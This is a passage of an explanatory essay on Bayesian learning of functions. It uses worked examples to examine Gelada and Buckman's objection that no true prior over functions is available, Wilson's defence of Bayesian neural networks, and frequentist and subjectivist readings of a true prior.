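# The true prior over functions, and what Bayesian learning loses by replacing it with a chosen one

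## Learning a function from data by Bayes' rule

Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over possible answers and revises it as observations come in. In machine learning the answer is usually a function, a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the animal in it. The starting distribution is called the prior. The prior matters because a finite set of examples never determines by itself what the function does on inputs outside the set. In a 2020 blog post, the machine learning researchers Gelada and Buckman objected that nobody has the real distribution of functions that solve tasks, and that practitioners use an arbitrary one instead. An example with four inputs can introduce most of the concepts needed to judge that objection.

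### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A task is a prediction problem, and its target function f* gives the correct output f*(x) for each input x. The learner does not know f*, but has a dataset D of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), where each yᵢ is the output observed at xᵢ. If the number of inputs is finite, a function is a list of outputs, one per input, and Gelada and Buckman recommend picturing it that way. With n inputs and k possible labels, there are kⁿ such lists.

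The prior over functions, q(f), gives each candidate f a probability before anyone has looked at the data. The probabilities sum to 1:

Σ q(f) = 1, over all candidates f.

The likelihood, p(D | f), is the probability of the observed outputs on the supposition that f is the target. When the labels contain no errors it takes only two values:

p(D | f) = 1 if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair in D, and 0 otherwise.

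Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each function accounts for the data:

q(f | D) = p(D | f) q(f) / q(D), where q(D) = Σ p(D | g) q(g), over all candidates g.

The denominator q(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior assigns to the observed data as a whole. It does not depend on f, and dividing by it makes the posterior sum to 1. When the data contain no errors, Bayes' rule gives zero probability to every function that disagrees with a data point and scales up the rest by the same factor, so the remaining functions keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior.

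A learner mostly wants a prediction at some new input x, and for that one averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

q(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, f) q(f | D), over all candidates f.

Here p(y | x, f) is the probability of seeing the output y at x if f is the target. Without label errors it is again 1 or 0, so the posterior predictive for y is the total posterior probability of the functions with f(x) = y.

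Everyone in this debate accepts the formulas. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, point out that "Bayes' rule" refers both to a theorem about conditional probability and to the principle that conditioning is the right way to update prior beliefs. The theorem holds for any prior, so Gelada and Buckman write Pr(f) for the supposed real distribution that target functions come from and q(f) for the one a practitioner works with.

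### Four inputs and two priors

There are 2⁴ = 16 functions that assign a label of 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, a, b, c and d. We can write each function as a string of its four labels in that order, so 0110 is the function with label 0 at a, 1 at b, 1 at c and 0 at d. Suppose a learner has seen that a, b and c all have label 0 and must predict the label at d.

Only 0000 and 0001 agree with the data. A uniform prior gives each of the 16 functions probability 1/16, so the marginal likelihood is 2/16 = 1/8. Each of the two remaining functions then has posterior probability (1/16) / (1/8) = 1/2. The posterior predictive probability of label 0 at d is therefore 1/2, the same as before the three observations, so they have taught the learner nothing about the label at d.

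A second learner suspects that the function is constant, so its prior puts 1/4 on 0000, 1/4 on 1111 and 1/28 on each of the other 14 functions. The same two functions fit the data. The marginal likelihood is 1/4 + 1/28 = 2/7, and the posterior probability of 0000 is (1/4) / (2/7) = 7/8. The second learner is therefore 87.5% sure of a label to which the first gives a probability of 50%. Both apply Bayes' rule to the same data, so the difference comes entirely from their priors.

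Before any data arrive, both priors give even odds for the label at each of the inputs a, b, c and d. They differ in how the labels depend on each other. Under the uniform prior, the labels are independent, so the probability of a 0 at d stays at 1/2 however many zeros are seen at the other inputs. Under the second prior, it rises from 1/2 to 5/7 after one zero, 4/5 after two and 7/8 after three. Everything a Bayesian learner infers about unseen inputs from seen ones comes from the dependence between their labels in the prior.

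More data of the same kind would not help the first learner. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states that a uniform prior over all kⁿ functions becomes, after m observations, a uniform posterior over the kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions that fit. With two possible labels and a thousand inputs, a learner that has seen 999 of them still gives each label a probability of 1/2 on the last. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, reach the same conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no classifier beats random guessing on unseen points when its performance is averaged over all possible labellings. They explain that this average treats every labelling as equally likely, which makes learning impossible. A uniform prior over functions is therefore a strong assumption that the labels already seen carry no information about the rest.

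The second learner can still be wrong. If the target is 0001, it is confidently wrong even though it made no mistake in the calculation. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) stress that, in Bayesian decisions generally, an action can be optimal given someone's beliefs even when those beliefs match reality badly.

### Doubt about the function and noise in the labels

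In the example so far, the labels contain no errors, so the label at d is uncertain only because we don't know which of two functions is the target. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and observing the label at d would remove it. Noise produces aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove. Suppose the target is known to be 0000, but the clerk who records the labels gets one in ten wrong at random. The next recorded label at d is then 0 with probability 0.9, and more data will not change that probability. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise says that someone who knew the exact probability of every label at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if several labels were still possible.

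Most real problems combine noisy labels with uncertainty about the function. Suppose the careless clerk records the labels for the second learner, who does not know that the target is 0000. A function that disagrees with a recorded label now loses probability but is not ruled out, because its likelihood is multiplied by 0.9 for each match and 0.1 for each mismatch. After three recorded zeros, the probability that f*(d) is 0 is about 0.84, a little below the earlier 7/8. The probability that the next *recorded* label is 0 is lower, about 0.77, because the clerk may record that label wrongly.

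The usual way to separate the two parts uses Shannon entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. In the form that Bickford Smith and colleagues examine, written here for functions, it runs:

epistemic part = H[q(y | x, D)] − Σ q(f | D) H[p(y | x, f)].

The first term is the entropy of the prediction. The second is the entropy that would remain if one knew the function, averaged over the posterior. For the learner with the careless clerk, the total is about 0.77 bits, of which 0.47 is noise and 0.30 is doubt about the function. In the error-free version the noise term is zero, and the epistemic uncertainty after the three zeros is 1 bit under the uniform prior and 0.54 bits under the other. The epistemic uncertainty that a Bayesian method gives therefore depends on the prior as much as the prediction does.

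The split is less clear-cut than the formula suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the model and which input features it includes. If the clerk errs only on Mondays, adding the day of the week to the input makes much of the noise learnable. Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that researchers use each of the two terms for several different quantities. They add that the epistemic part, computed from finite data, is only an estimate of how much uncertainty infinite data would remove, and can be a very poor one.

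### Gaussian processes

With four inputs, one can write out every function. This is impossible for functions of time or of the pixels in an image, so the prior has to take another form. Bayes' rule still applies, with integrals in place of sums and densities in place of probabilities. Yan and colleagues explain that the posterior exists even when the model is too large for the densities to exist.

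The Gaussian process is the standard example of a prior placed directly on functions. By the definition that Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, give, it is a collection of random variables of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian distribution. The random variables here are the values f(x), one for each input. To specify the prior one needs a mean, which is often zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common kernel makes the covariance close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and lets it fall towards 0 with distance, so that functions drawn from the prior are smooth. Rasmussen and Williams suggest a picture of learning that matches the four-input case exactly: draw functions from the prior and throw away those that miss the data. Nobody computes it that way, since for Gaussians a formula gives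 the result at once. If K is the matrix of covariances among the observed inputs, k the column of covariances between them and the new input x, and y the column of observed values, then the prediction at x is Gaussian with

mean = kᵀK⁻¹y and variance = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

(If the observations carry Gaussian noise of variance σ², one adds σ² to each diagonal entry of K.)

*Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2026) works through a small case in which someone takes noiseless measurements of a signal at times 0, 1 and 2.5 and wants to predict its value at time 2. The prior has mean zero and kernel exp(−(t − t′)²), so the value at time 2 has covariance 0.018 with the reading at time 0, 0.368 with the one at 1 and 0.779 with the one at 2.5. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the three readings, with weights −0.104, 0.328 and 0.744 respectively. For example,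 readings of 0, 1 and 1 would give a prediction of about 1.07. The variance at time 2 falls from 1 before the data to about 0.30 after them.

The formula for the variance does not include the readings, so once the measurement times are fixed, the prior's kernel alone determines the error bar at time 2. If we replace the kernel with exp(−100(t − t′)²), values half a unit apart become practically unrelated. The same three readings then give a prediction with a mean of almost exactly 0 and a variance of 1, the same as with no measurements. This is the continuous counterpart of the uniform prior. Wilson (2020) notes in passing in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that a vague prior placed directly on functions corresponds to white noise and would be disastrous.

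### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, and ordinary training searches for one good setting of them. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, list overconfident predictions among the weaknesses of networks trained in this way. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Gillis and Trappenberg trace the idea to David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. The practitioner chooses a prior on the weights, p(w), often an independent Gaussian for each. Since every setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, a prior on weights brings a prior on functions with it. Prediction then averages over weights where the earlier formula averaged over functions:

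p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

The simplest case is a network with one input and no hidden layer, which is a straight line, f(x) = w₁ + w₂x. If the intercept w₁ and the slope w₂ each have a standard Gaussian prior, each draw from the prior is a line. Rasmussen and Williams update this prior on three noisy data points, which determine the slope well and the intercept poorly. Because the prior has more influence where the data are weak, the posterior slope stays close to the value fitted from the data alone, while the intercept is pulled towards zero, the prior mean. A network with hidden layers works in the same way, except that each draw of the weights gives a curve, and it is much harder to see which curves a Gaussian on the weights makes likely.

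Wilson argues that this averaging is what makes a method Bayesian, more than the prior or Bayes' rule. Many different settings of a large network's weights can fit the same data but give different predictions on new inputs. Ordinary training uses only one of these settings, while the average weights them all by their posterior probability. The spread of their predictions should widen as x moves away from the data, because more functions remain compatible with the observations there.

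The exact posterior usually cannot be computed. Its denominator is an integral over every setting of the weights, which nobody can evaluate for a network with millions of weights. For Gaussian processes, the exact posterior can be computed only when the noise is Gaussian, and even then the number of steps in the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of observations.

Approximate inference replaces the exact posterior with something computable. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) describes two main routes. One uses optimisation to fit a simpler distribution, such as a separate Gaussian for each weight. The other draws a finite sample of weight settings, approximately from the posterior, and averages their predictions.

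## The argument that the true prior is never available

The dispute started on Twitter, where Gelada asserted that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Wilson published a defence of them and expanded it into *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* on 11 January 2020. Gelada and Buckman replied in *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks* that most responses had missed the point, and explained their reasoning at length. They later added a warning above the post that this old version might make Bayesians angry, with a link to an update "with the same content", presumably in a softer tone.

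Gelada and Buckman approve of Bayesian inference in general, but they object to the claim that the output of a Bayesian neural network captures epistemic uncertainty. They think it can do so only with a highly informative prior, and they know of no work showing that the usual priors are informative enough.

### The argument in five steps

The post is informal, but its main line runs as follows.

1. Target functions come from a real distribution, Pr(f), and the f* that a learner faces is one draw from it.
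2. Posterior uncertainty is useful only if the working prior q(f) is close to Pr(f).
3. Nobody knows Pr(f).
4. An "uninformative" q(f) is no safe substitute.
5. Whoever reports posterior uncertainty as real uncertainty therefore owes evidence that q(f) is a good prior.

If target functions do come from Pr(f), a learner who starts from Pr(f) ends up with probabilities that match frequencies. Take the four inputs a, b, c and d again, and suppose that tasks in the world follow the second learner's prior. Seven in eight of the tasks with label 0 at a, b and c then also have label 0 at d, so a learner who is 87.5% sure of that label is right 87.5% of the time. If tasks follow the uniform distribution instead, the same learner makes the same calculation and is still 87.5% sure, but is right half the time. This matters for the use Gelada and Buckman have in mind, which is abstaining from predictions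 in sensitive applications when the uncertainty is high.

The second premise is too strong. A prior with 7/8 on 0000, 1/8 on 0001 and nothing on the other functions is far from the Pr(f) just described, yet after three zeros it gives exactly the right probability at d. So q(f) needs to agree with Pr(f) only on the predictions that someone will make with it. Gelada and Buckman do not define "close", and the rest of their argument depends only on the weaker requirement that the prior should favour functions that generalise well.

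Gelada and Buckman support the premise that nobody knows Pr(f) with little more than a rhetorical question: who could claim to know the real distribution of functions that solve classification tasks? The premise is hard to dispute, and Arbel and colleagues go further, holding that no universal prior, valid for any task, can exist. But one can know something about a distribution without knowing it exactly. Someone who could not write down the distribution of adult heights can still be certain that 1.7 metres is more common than 2.5. Gelada and Buckman move quickly from "we never have Pr(f)" to the statement that practitioners choose an "arbitrary" prior, and that second statement needs its own argument.

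Proponents of this argument expect two defences of the usual choice of prior. Some Bayesians hold that an uninformative prior is sound when the true one is unknown. Others hold that a neural network's structure turns a vague prior on the weights into a good prior on functions.

One problem with the first defence is the word "uninformative", because priors that are flat in different quantities can give different predictions. Suppose the label at some input is noisy and equals 1 with an unknown probability θ. A prior that is flat in θ gives the next label a probability of 1/2 of being 1, while a prior that is flat in θ² gives 2/3. After one observed label of 1, these probabilities become 2/3 and 3/4. Wilson writes that a model average under a vague weight prior is "invariant to reparametrization". That is true if one converts the prior along with the parameters, but then it is true of every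 prior. Someone who instead puts a flat prior on the new parameters has changed the prior and will generally get different predictions.

Gelada and Buckman's own objection to uninformative priors is different, and it is the most original part of the post.

### Two functions that fit the data keep their prior ratio

Suppose that every label in the dataset D is correct, and that a larger dataset C contains D plus more inputs, some with wrong labels. Gelada and Buckman cite a 2017 result by Zhang and colleagues, who found that neural networks can fit such a dataset perfectly, wrong labels included. Let g be the function a network computes after fitting C perfectly. Then g agrees with every pair in D, but it will do badly on a test set because the network has also learned the wrong labels.

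Both f* and g fit D, so both have a likelihood of 1. Dividing one posterior probability by the other gives

q(f* | D) / q(g | D) = [1 · q(f*) / q(D)] / [1 · q(g) / q(D)] = q(f*) / q(g).

Two functions that agree at every observed input have the same likelihood, even if the labels are noisy. The likelihoods and the marginal likelihood q(D) therefore cancel, and the ratio of the functions' posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. For example, the second learner's prior gives 0000 a probability of 1/4 and 0001 a probability of 1/28, a ratio of seven to one. After three zeros, the posterior probabilities are 7/8 and 1/8, which is still seven to one.

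Gelada and Buckman call a prior q generalisation-agnostic if it gives similar probability to a function f* that generalises well and a function g that generalises badly, so that q(f*) ≈ q(g). With such a prior, the posterior probabilities given a dataset D are also similar, so q(f* | D) ≈ q(g | D). The two functions give different outputs at some input x outside D. Gelada and Buckman conclude that under this prior no dataset, however big, will reduce the uncertainty about the right output at x.

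Two details need fixing before we can test the conclusion. The first is the sign ≈, which has to mean that the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. With a thousand inputs and two labels there are about 10³⁰¹ functions, so nearly all of them have a prior probability of almost exactly zero. Two such probabilities can agree to hundreds of decimal places even when one is a billion times the other. Dividing by q(D), which is also tiny after many observations, would then magnify the small difference between them.

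A given g is ruled out as soon as D includes an input where g is wrong. For the argument to hold "however big" D is, there must be a new bad function for each new dataset, and the prior must be agnostic about that one too. With two labels and u unseen inputs, there are 2ᵘ − 1 functions to choose from that fit the data perfectly and differ from f* somewhere.

### From pairs of functions to total probability

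The ratio formula is correct, but it is about one pair of functions at a time. The prediction at x depends on all the functions that fit the data, grouped by their output at x:

q(y | x, D) = M(y) / Σ M(y′), where M(y) = Σ q(g) over all g that fit D and have g(x) = y.

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible labels y′. If f* and some bad function tie, these totals can still take almost any values.

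Suppose two inputs are still unseen and four functions fit the data, each written as its pair of labels at those inputs. Let the posterior be 0.1 for (0,0), 0.7 for (0,1), 0.1 for (1,0) and 0.1 for (1,1), and let the target f* be (0,0). The target has the same posterior probability as (1,1), which is wrong at both inputs. By Gelada and Buckman's reasoning, the data should have taught the learner nothing about the first unseen label. Yet the learner gives the correct label there a probability of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Before the data, that probability could have been 0.5, for example if the prior gave every function the same probability as the function with all its labels swapped.

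The same posterior gives the correct label at the second input a probability of only 0.2, so this prior is a poor choice for accuracy. With more unseen inputs, a similarly spread-out posterior can predict every label correctly. Suppose there are ten unseen inputs and f* has label 0 at all of them. The posterior gives probability 0.1 to f*, 0.1 to the function that is wrong at all ten, and 0.08 to each of the ten functions that are wrong at exactly one. No function with nonzero probability is much more likely than another, and the worst possible function is as likely as f*. Yet at each input the correct label has probability 0.1 + 9 × 0.08 = 0.82. This happens because eleven of the twelve functions with nonzero probability are correct on at least nine inputs, and many other bad functions have zero probability.

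Giving f* a higher posterior probability than every other function is not enough either. Suppose that four inputs are unseen, and that f* labels all of them 0 and has posterior probability 0.2. Let the other 0.8 be spread evenly over the eight functions that label the first unseen input 1. Then f* is twice as likely as any other function, but the learner assigns probability 0.8 to the wrong label at that input.

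Gelada and Buckman's conclusion does follow from a stronger condition, that M(y), the total prior probability of the functions that fit the data and give an unseen input x the label y, is the same for every y, whatever the data and x. The uniform prior over functions meets this condition. With n inputs, k labels and m observed inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the functions that fit the data give x any particular label, and each function has prior probability 1/kⁿ. So M(y) is 1/kᵐ⁺¹ for every y, and the posterior predictive probability of each label stays at 1/k.

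So far, then, the objection works only against a prior that is literally uninformative about functions. Showing that a particular network prior is useless would require showing that the totals balance, and the existence of a badly generalising function that ties with f* is no evidence that they do.

### Why Gaussian weight priors might be agnostic

Nobody trains a neural network with a uniform prior over functions, but Gelada and Buckman doubt that the usual independent Gaussians on the weights can tell functions that generalise well from functions that generalise badly. They argue that a Gaussian density is smooth, so nearby settings of the weights have similar probability, and that training from a random starting point hardly moves the weights, whether the labels are correct or corrupted. The weights that compute f* and those that compute g should therefore lie close together and have similar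 prior probability.

The post calls this part "pure speculation" and asks readers for references. The caution is justified because both steps from weights to functions are doubtful.

When a network has many weights, even a smooth prior density can differ greatly between nearby settings of them. Suppose there are a million weights, each with a standard Gaussian prior, and every weight in a typical draw shrinks by 0.1%. The sum of the squared weights is about a million, so the log density rises by about 1,000 and the density itself by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴. The two settings are close by ordinary standards, but their densities are not similar in the sense that the ratio formula requires.

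The prior probability of a function also differs from the density at one setting of the weights. Many settings compute the same function, or nearly the same one, and q(f) is their total probability. If the settings that compute f* fill a much larger region than those that compute g, f* is far more probable under the prior, even when the density is the same everywhere. Gelada and Buckman's two facts concern distances and densities but not the volume of these regions.

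The prior can be informative even when the weights hardly move. In *Recent Developments in Bayesian Deep Learning*, slides for a Cambridge reading group, Swaroop and Foong (2020) note that deep Bayesian networks become Gaussian processes as their layers become infinitely wide. With an ordinary kernel, such a prior lets observed data inform predictions at unseen inputs. Gelada and Buckman praise closely related work on the "neural tangent kernel", which describes how very wide networks learn, because networks are simple to analyse in that limit, but they do not consider what it implies for their own speculation.

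They admit that the speculation has an awkward consequence. If the usual priors were agnostic, Bayesian neural networks should fail on new inputs, but in practice these networks generalise and seem to give reasonable uncertainty estimates. They suggest that approximate inference misses the true posterior, and that this error is why the networks predict well. Whether the usual priors are agnostic in the sense of total probability is an empirical question that can't be settled by looking at the Gaussian formula.

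### What Wilson's replies leave standing

Wilson's note predates the post, so it responds to the debate on Twitter and never mentions Pr(f). But most of its points are relevant to one or more of the five premises.

Wilson's account treats a prior as a description of our beliefs and doesn't require it to match a real distribution of tasks. A vague prior over weights is often "a reasonable description" of what we believe before seeing the data, since we want a certain kind of network but have no opinion about its individual weights. If a prior only has to describe somebody's beliefs, it cannot be wrong for failing to match Pr(f), which may not exist. This avoids the first premise, but it does little to help a doctor who wants to know how often diagnoses given a probability of 87.5% are correct.

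Wilson responds to the premise that useful uncertainty requires a good prior by arguing that a prior isn't what makes a method Bayesian. Ordinary training can use a prior too, but it then picks the single setting of weights with the highest posterior density. Wilson does not count this as Bayesian because it relies on one hypothesis, in effect replacing the posterior with a spike at one point. Wilson argues that a crude Gaussian would usually be a better approximation because it keeps more than one of the settings that fit the data.

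This is a good case for averaging, but the weights in the average come from the posterior, which depends on the prior. The first learner in the four-input example averages exactly over every function that fits the data, and learns nothing about d. Wilson also points out that a Bayesian average assumes one hypothesis is correct. If the truth is a combination of several, the average's predictions may get worse with more data. So averaging still requires a suitable prior, and the weaker form of the premise still holds.

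Part of the disagreement is about what the word "Bayesian" means. Gelada and Buckman complain that many researchers apply it to any method that handles uncertainty, and they insist on a prior updated by Bayes' rule. The definition affects whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. These are sets of networks trained separately from different random starting points, whose predictions are then averaged. Gelada and Buckman say that ensembles consistently outperform Bayesian neural networks, and treat this as evidence against Bayesian neural networks. Wilson counts an ensemble as an approximate Bayesian average, and a better one than many methods with "Bayesian" in their name, because separate training runs find very different solutions while those methods explore the neighbourhood of one. Wilson adds that the comparison may be unfair, since training a network many times takes much more computation.

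Wilson concedes that nobody has the true prior. The prior will "certainly be imperfect", and so will the likelihood and the form of the network, whether or not the method is Bayesian. I think everyone in the debate could accept this, but it doesn't settle the matter, because some imperfect assumptions do more harm than others. The second learner's prior and the uniform prior are both imperfect for most tasks, but only the uniform one makes learning impossible.

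The strongest reply concerns uninformative priors. Wilson rejects vague priors directly on functions but defends vague priors on weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so whatever its weights, it treats a pattern in one corner much as it treats the same pattern in another. A vague prior on its weights is therefore a structured prior on functions. Gelada and Buckman knew this defence and doubted it, mainly because networks can fit corrupted labels.

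Wilson answers that doubt in a longer version of the note, which he released on 29 January, after the post. He distinguishes a prior's support, the set of functions to which it gives some probability, from its inductive biases, which are how it divides the probability among them. A network's ability to fit random labels reflects its support. Wilson wants the support to be large because many explanations of a problem are possible, even if most are improbable.

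A Gaussian process prior can allow any values and still favor some over others. With the kernel exp(−(t − t′)²), any pair of values at times 0 and 0.5 is possible, so the process can fit noise, but the prior density of the values 1 and 1 is about 52 times that of 1 and −1. The much narrower kernel exp(−100(t − t′)²) also allows any pair, but it gives these two pairs practically the same density.

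Wilson then states the condition in terms of totals, saying that researchers have built neural networks so that for typical problems "the mass of good solutions would reasonably exceed the mass of bad solutions". Wilson adds that good solutions tend to lie in flat regions, where changing the weights does not raise the error much, and that in a space with very many dimensions these regions take up far more volume than the regions around bad solutions. The argument from smooth densities leaves this out. Including it repairs the flaw in Gelada and Buckman's test and gives a reason to think that ordinary networks pass the test. But the claim about mass describes what the designers of networks intended. Wilson supports the claim about volume with other researchers' observations, and does not measure how much prior probability falls on good functions.

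The two sides agreed on more of the theory than their tone suggested. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, grant that a model with wide support may fail to settle on a good solution if it spreads that support too evenly. This is the sound part of the objection to generalisation-agnostic priors. The two sides still disagreed about whether Gaussian weight priors spread their probability in this way. Wilson (2021), in the talk abstract *Examining Critiques in Bayesian Deep Learning*, still held that these priors are imperfect, like any prior, but have desirable properties as priors over functions.

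Wilson's final defence is to compare Bayesian averaging with the standard alternative, which is to train a single network and ignore epistemic uncertainty. This leads to overconfidence, with the network typically giving the label it predicts a much higher probability than the label's actual frequency warrants. The comparison is a persuasive reason to prefer a Bayesian average to a single network, but a much weaker reason to trust the average's estimates, which can be better than the network's and still be bad. Gelada and Buckman also mention a third option, concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average over a random sample is likely to differ from the true average and yield confidence intervals without a prior over functions.

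The remaining dispute is over the burden of proof. As evidence, Wilson cites a series of methods that improved accuracy and calibration with vague weight priors. Gelada and Buckman would answer that these results come from a prior, a network and an approximation working together, so they are not evidence for the prior alone. In their view, a Bayesian neural network with an arbitrary prior is one more architecture, and its prior is one more setting to tune. Good test results justify using it, as they would any other architecture, but they do not make its output a measure of our uncertainty about f*.

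That April, Swaroop and Foong described the two attitudes as those of a "pragmatist" and a "purist". The pragmatist wants good predictions and does not care how good the prior or the inference is. The purist wants a prior we believe in and accurate inference from it, expects improving either to improve the predictions, and reconsiders the model if it doesn't. The purist expressly forbids "bad model + bad inference = good predictions", which Gelada and Buckman suspected was happening.

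## What a true distribution over functions could be

Gelada and Buckman do not explain what kind of probability their real distribution Pr(f) is. Bayes' rule cannot settle this, because frequentists and Bayesians use the same axioms of probability and disagree only about what probabilities mean (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, *The Bayesian Way*, 2025). Pr(f) might be a frequency among tasks, a person's degree of belief, the result of a rule for describing ignorance, or a prior that favours functions with short computer programs. These candidates differ in whether they exist, whether they are unique, and whether anyone could write them down.

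### A frequency in a population of tasks

In the most literal reading, the true probability Pr(f) is the proportion of tasks in a collection whose target function is f, where all the tasks have the same possible inputs and labels. If the collection is finite, these proportions exist, and someone with a complete list of the tasks and their target functions could calculate them by counting.

The hard part is choosing the collection of tasks. Suppose a clinic wants a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. This task belongs to the population of tasks about skin photographs, and also to the larger populations of medical image tasks and of all image tasks. Suppose that removing the colour from an image leaves the correct label unchanged in 90% of all image tasks, 60% of medical ones and 20% of those about skin. A learner whose prior matches the population then gives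 this property of f* a probability of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2, each of which is correct for its population. Even a fixed population needs a rule for counting tasks, since sorting cats from dogs might count once, or once for each of the thousands of people who have trained a network to do it.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defended the frequency interpretation, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The narrowest possible class contains only the clinic's own task, and f* has frequency 1 in it. That would be the perfect prior, but nobody could write it down without already knowing f*. We therefore have to use a broader class, and how broad depends on how many similar tasks somebody has recorded, which is not a fact about the clinic's task. The advice also fails when classes overlap. The mole task may belong both to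 the tasks that dermatologists labelled and to the tasks that use phone cameras, and neither class contains the other. Reichenbach thought the only option in such a case was to collect data on the tasks that belong to both.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek divides the reference class problem into two. The metaphysical problem is which class gives a single case its real probability. Hájek dissolves it by taking conditional probability as basic, so that all probabilities are relative to some condition. On this view Pr(f) is incomplete, and we should write Pr(f | C), where C is the population. The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities should guide a particular person, and Hájek concedes that it remains. He also argues that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to constrain our inferences,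 not only frequentism.

The true distribution might instead be a physical chance, which would not require a population. David Wolpert, who proved the "no free lunch" theorems discussed below, once suggested that with enough knowledge of physics, the boundary conditions of the universe and human psychology, we could calculate the distribution of learning problems exactly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote this in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), but without a fuller account of these chances, they see little reason to believe that an objective distribution governs which learning problems arise. The chances would also depend on the moment from which they are calculated, so the reference class problem would return, with moments in time in place of populations. Given the state of the world a minute before the clinic wrote its specification, nearly all the chance would be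 on one function, while given the state a century earlier it would be spread over a great many.

### A degree of belief

In the preface to *Theory of Probability* (1970), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti declared that probability does not exist, meaning that there are no probabilities apart from people's opinions. On his view, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and there is no true prior for anyone to be ignorant of. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report Wolpert's remark that a Bayesian of this kind "automatically" knows the prior exactly.

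Opinions still have to be consistent with each other. Someone who would pay 0.6 for a ticket on label 0 at input d, and 0.6 for a ticket on label 1, would spend 1.2 on two tickets, exactly one of which pays 1, and so lose 0.2 whatever the label is. Sosa and colleagues describe another argument for the same requirement, based on five axioms about rational preferences between actions. Anyone who satisfies the axioms has degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability and revises them by Bayes' theorem. Neither argument singles out one set of opinions as correct, and both learners in the four-input example meet the requirement.

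De Finetti still had to explain why statisticians get so much use out of unknown probabilities, such as the bias of a coin. He explained it with a theorem about exchangeable sequences. A sequence of zeros and ones is exchangeable for someone if their probability for any finite run depends only on how many ones it contains, and not on their order. The representation theorem is that, for an exchangeable sequence that could continue for ever, there is exactly one distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

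P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ),

where s is the number of ones among y₁, …, yₙ. This is the formula of someone who believes in an unknown chance θ, has the prior μ over it, and thinks that each label is an independent draw. A flat μ, for example, gives a probability of 1/3 to two ones, 1/3 to two zeros and 1/6 to each of the mixed orders. The person need not believe in chances at all, only that order doesn't matter. The unknown θ is then the long-run frequency of ones that this person expects to see, and μ is their opinion about it.

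The same theorem holds when there are more than two outcomes, and the outcomes can be functions. Suppose someone expects an endless sequence of tasks with the same finite set of inputs and labels, and their opinions about the tasks do not depend on the order. They must then reason as if each task were drawn independently from an unknown distribution over functions. This is Gelada and Buckman's picture, including the unknown Pr(f), but here it follows from the person's judgment that order doesn't matter. That judgment again requires a population of tasks. For example, a dermatologist who would bet differently on mole tasks and chest X-ray tasks does not regard a mixed sequence of them as exchangeable.

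For the formula to hold, the sequence must also be able to continue forever. If we draw both balls from an urn containing one marked 0 and one marked 1, the order doesn't matter, since 01 and 10 each have probability 1/2. But the probability of drawing two 1s is zero, and in the formula that would force θ to be 0 with certainty, making it impossible to draw even one 1. People will only ever set finitely many tasks, so for those tasks an unknown Pr(f) is at best a good approximation.

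A subjectivist who calls a working prior "arbitrary" could mean that it is incoherent, that nobody has considered it, or that it is not the researcher's own. A proper distribution over a network's weights is never arbitrary in the sense of being incoherent, because it always induces a coherent distribution over functions. But nobody has considered the prior if a researcher puts a standard Gaussian on every weight out of habit, without looking at the functions that result. The prior may also not be the researcher's own. For example, the second learner's prior commits its owner to paying up to 0.875, after three zeros, for a ticket on label 0 at d. Someone who uses that prior but would refuse to pay 0.6 is reporting an uncertainty that they do not have.

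Judging by Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account of how people use Bayesian methods, this last charge is often fair. They distinguish a subjective stance, on which the prior encodes someone's beliefs, from a pragmatic one, which they attribute to most practitioners. The pragmatist assumes that the model, meaning everything to which the prior gives some probability, contains a correct description. The pragmatist then chooses how to divide the probability within the model for convenience, for good behaviour in the worst case, or for a mixture of these with real knowledge. One example they give is a Gaussian prior centred at 0 on the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple classifier. For the subjectivist, Bayesian prediction is the best possible according to that person's own beliefs. The pragmatist cannot claim this, and has to rely on theorems showing that under suitable conditions the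 posterior converges to the truth as data accumulate. A pragmatist's posterior after a few observations is neither a frequency nor anyone's opinion, so Gelada and Buckman's complaint applies to it even if de Finetti was right that there is no true prior.

### A rule for ignorance

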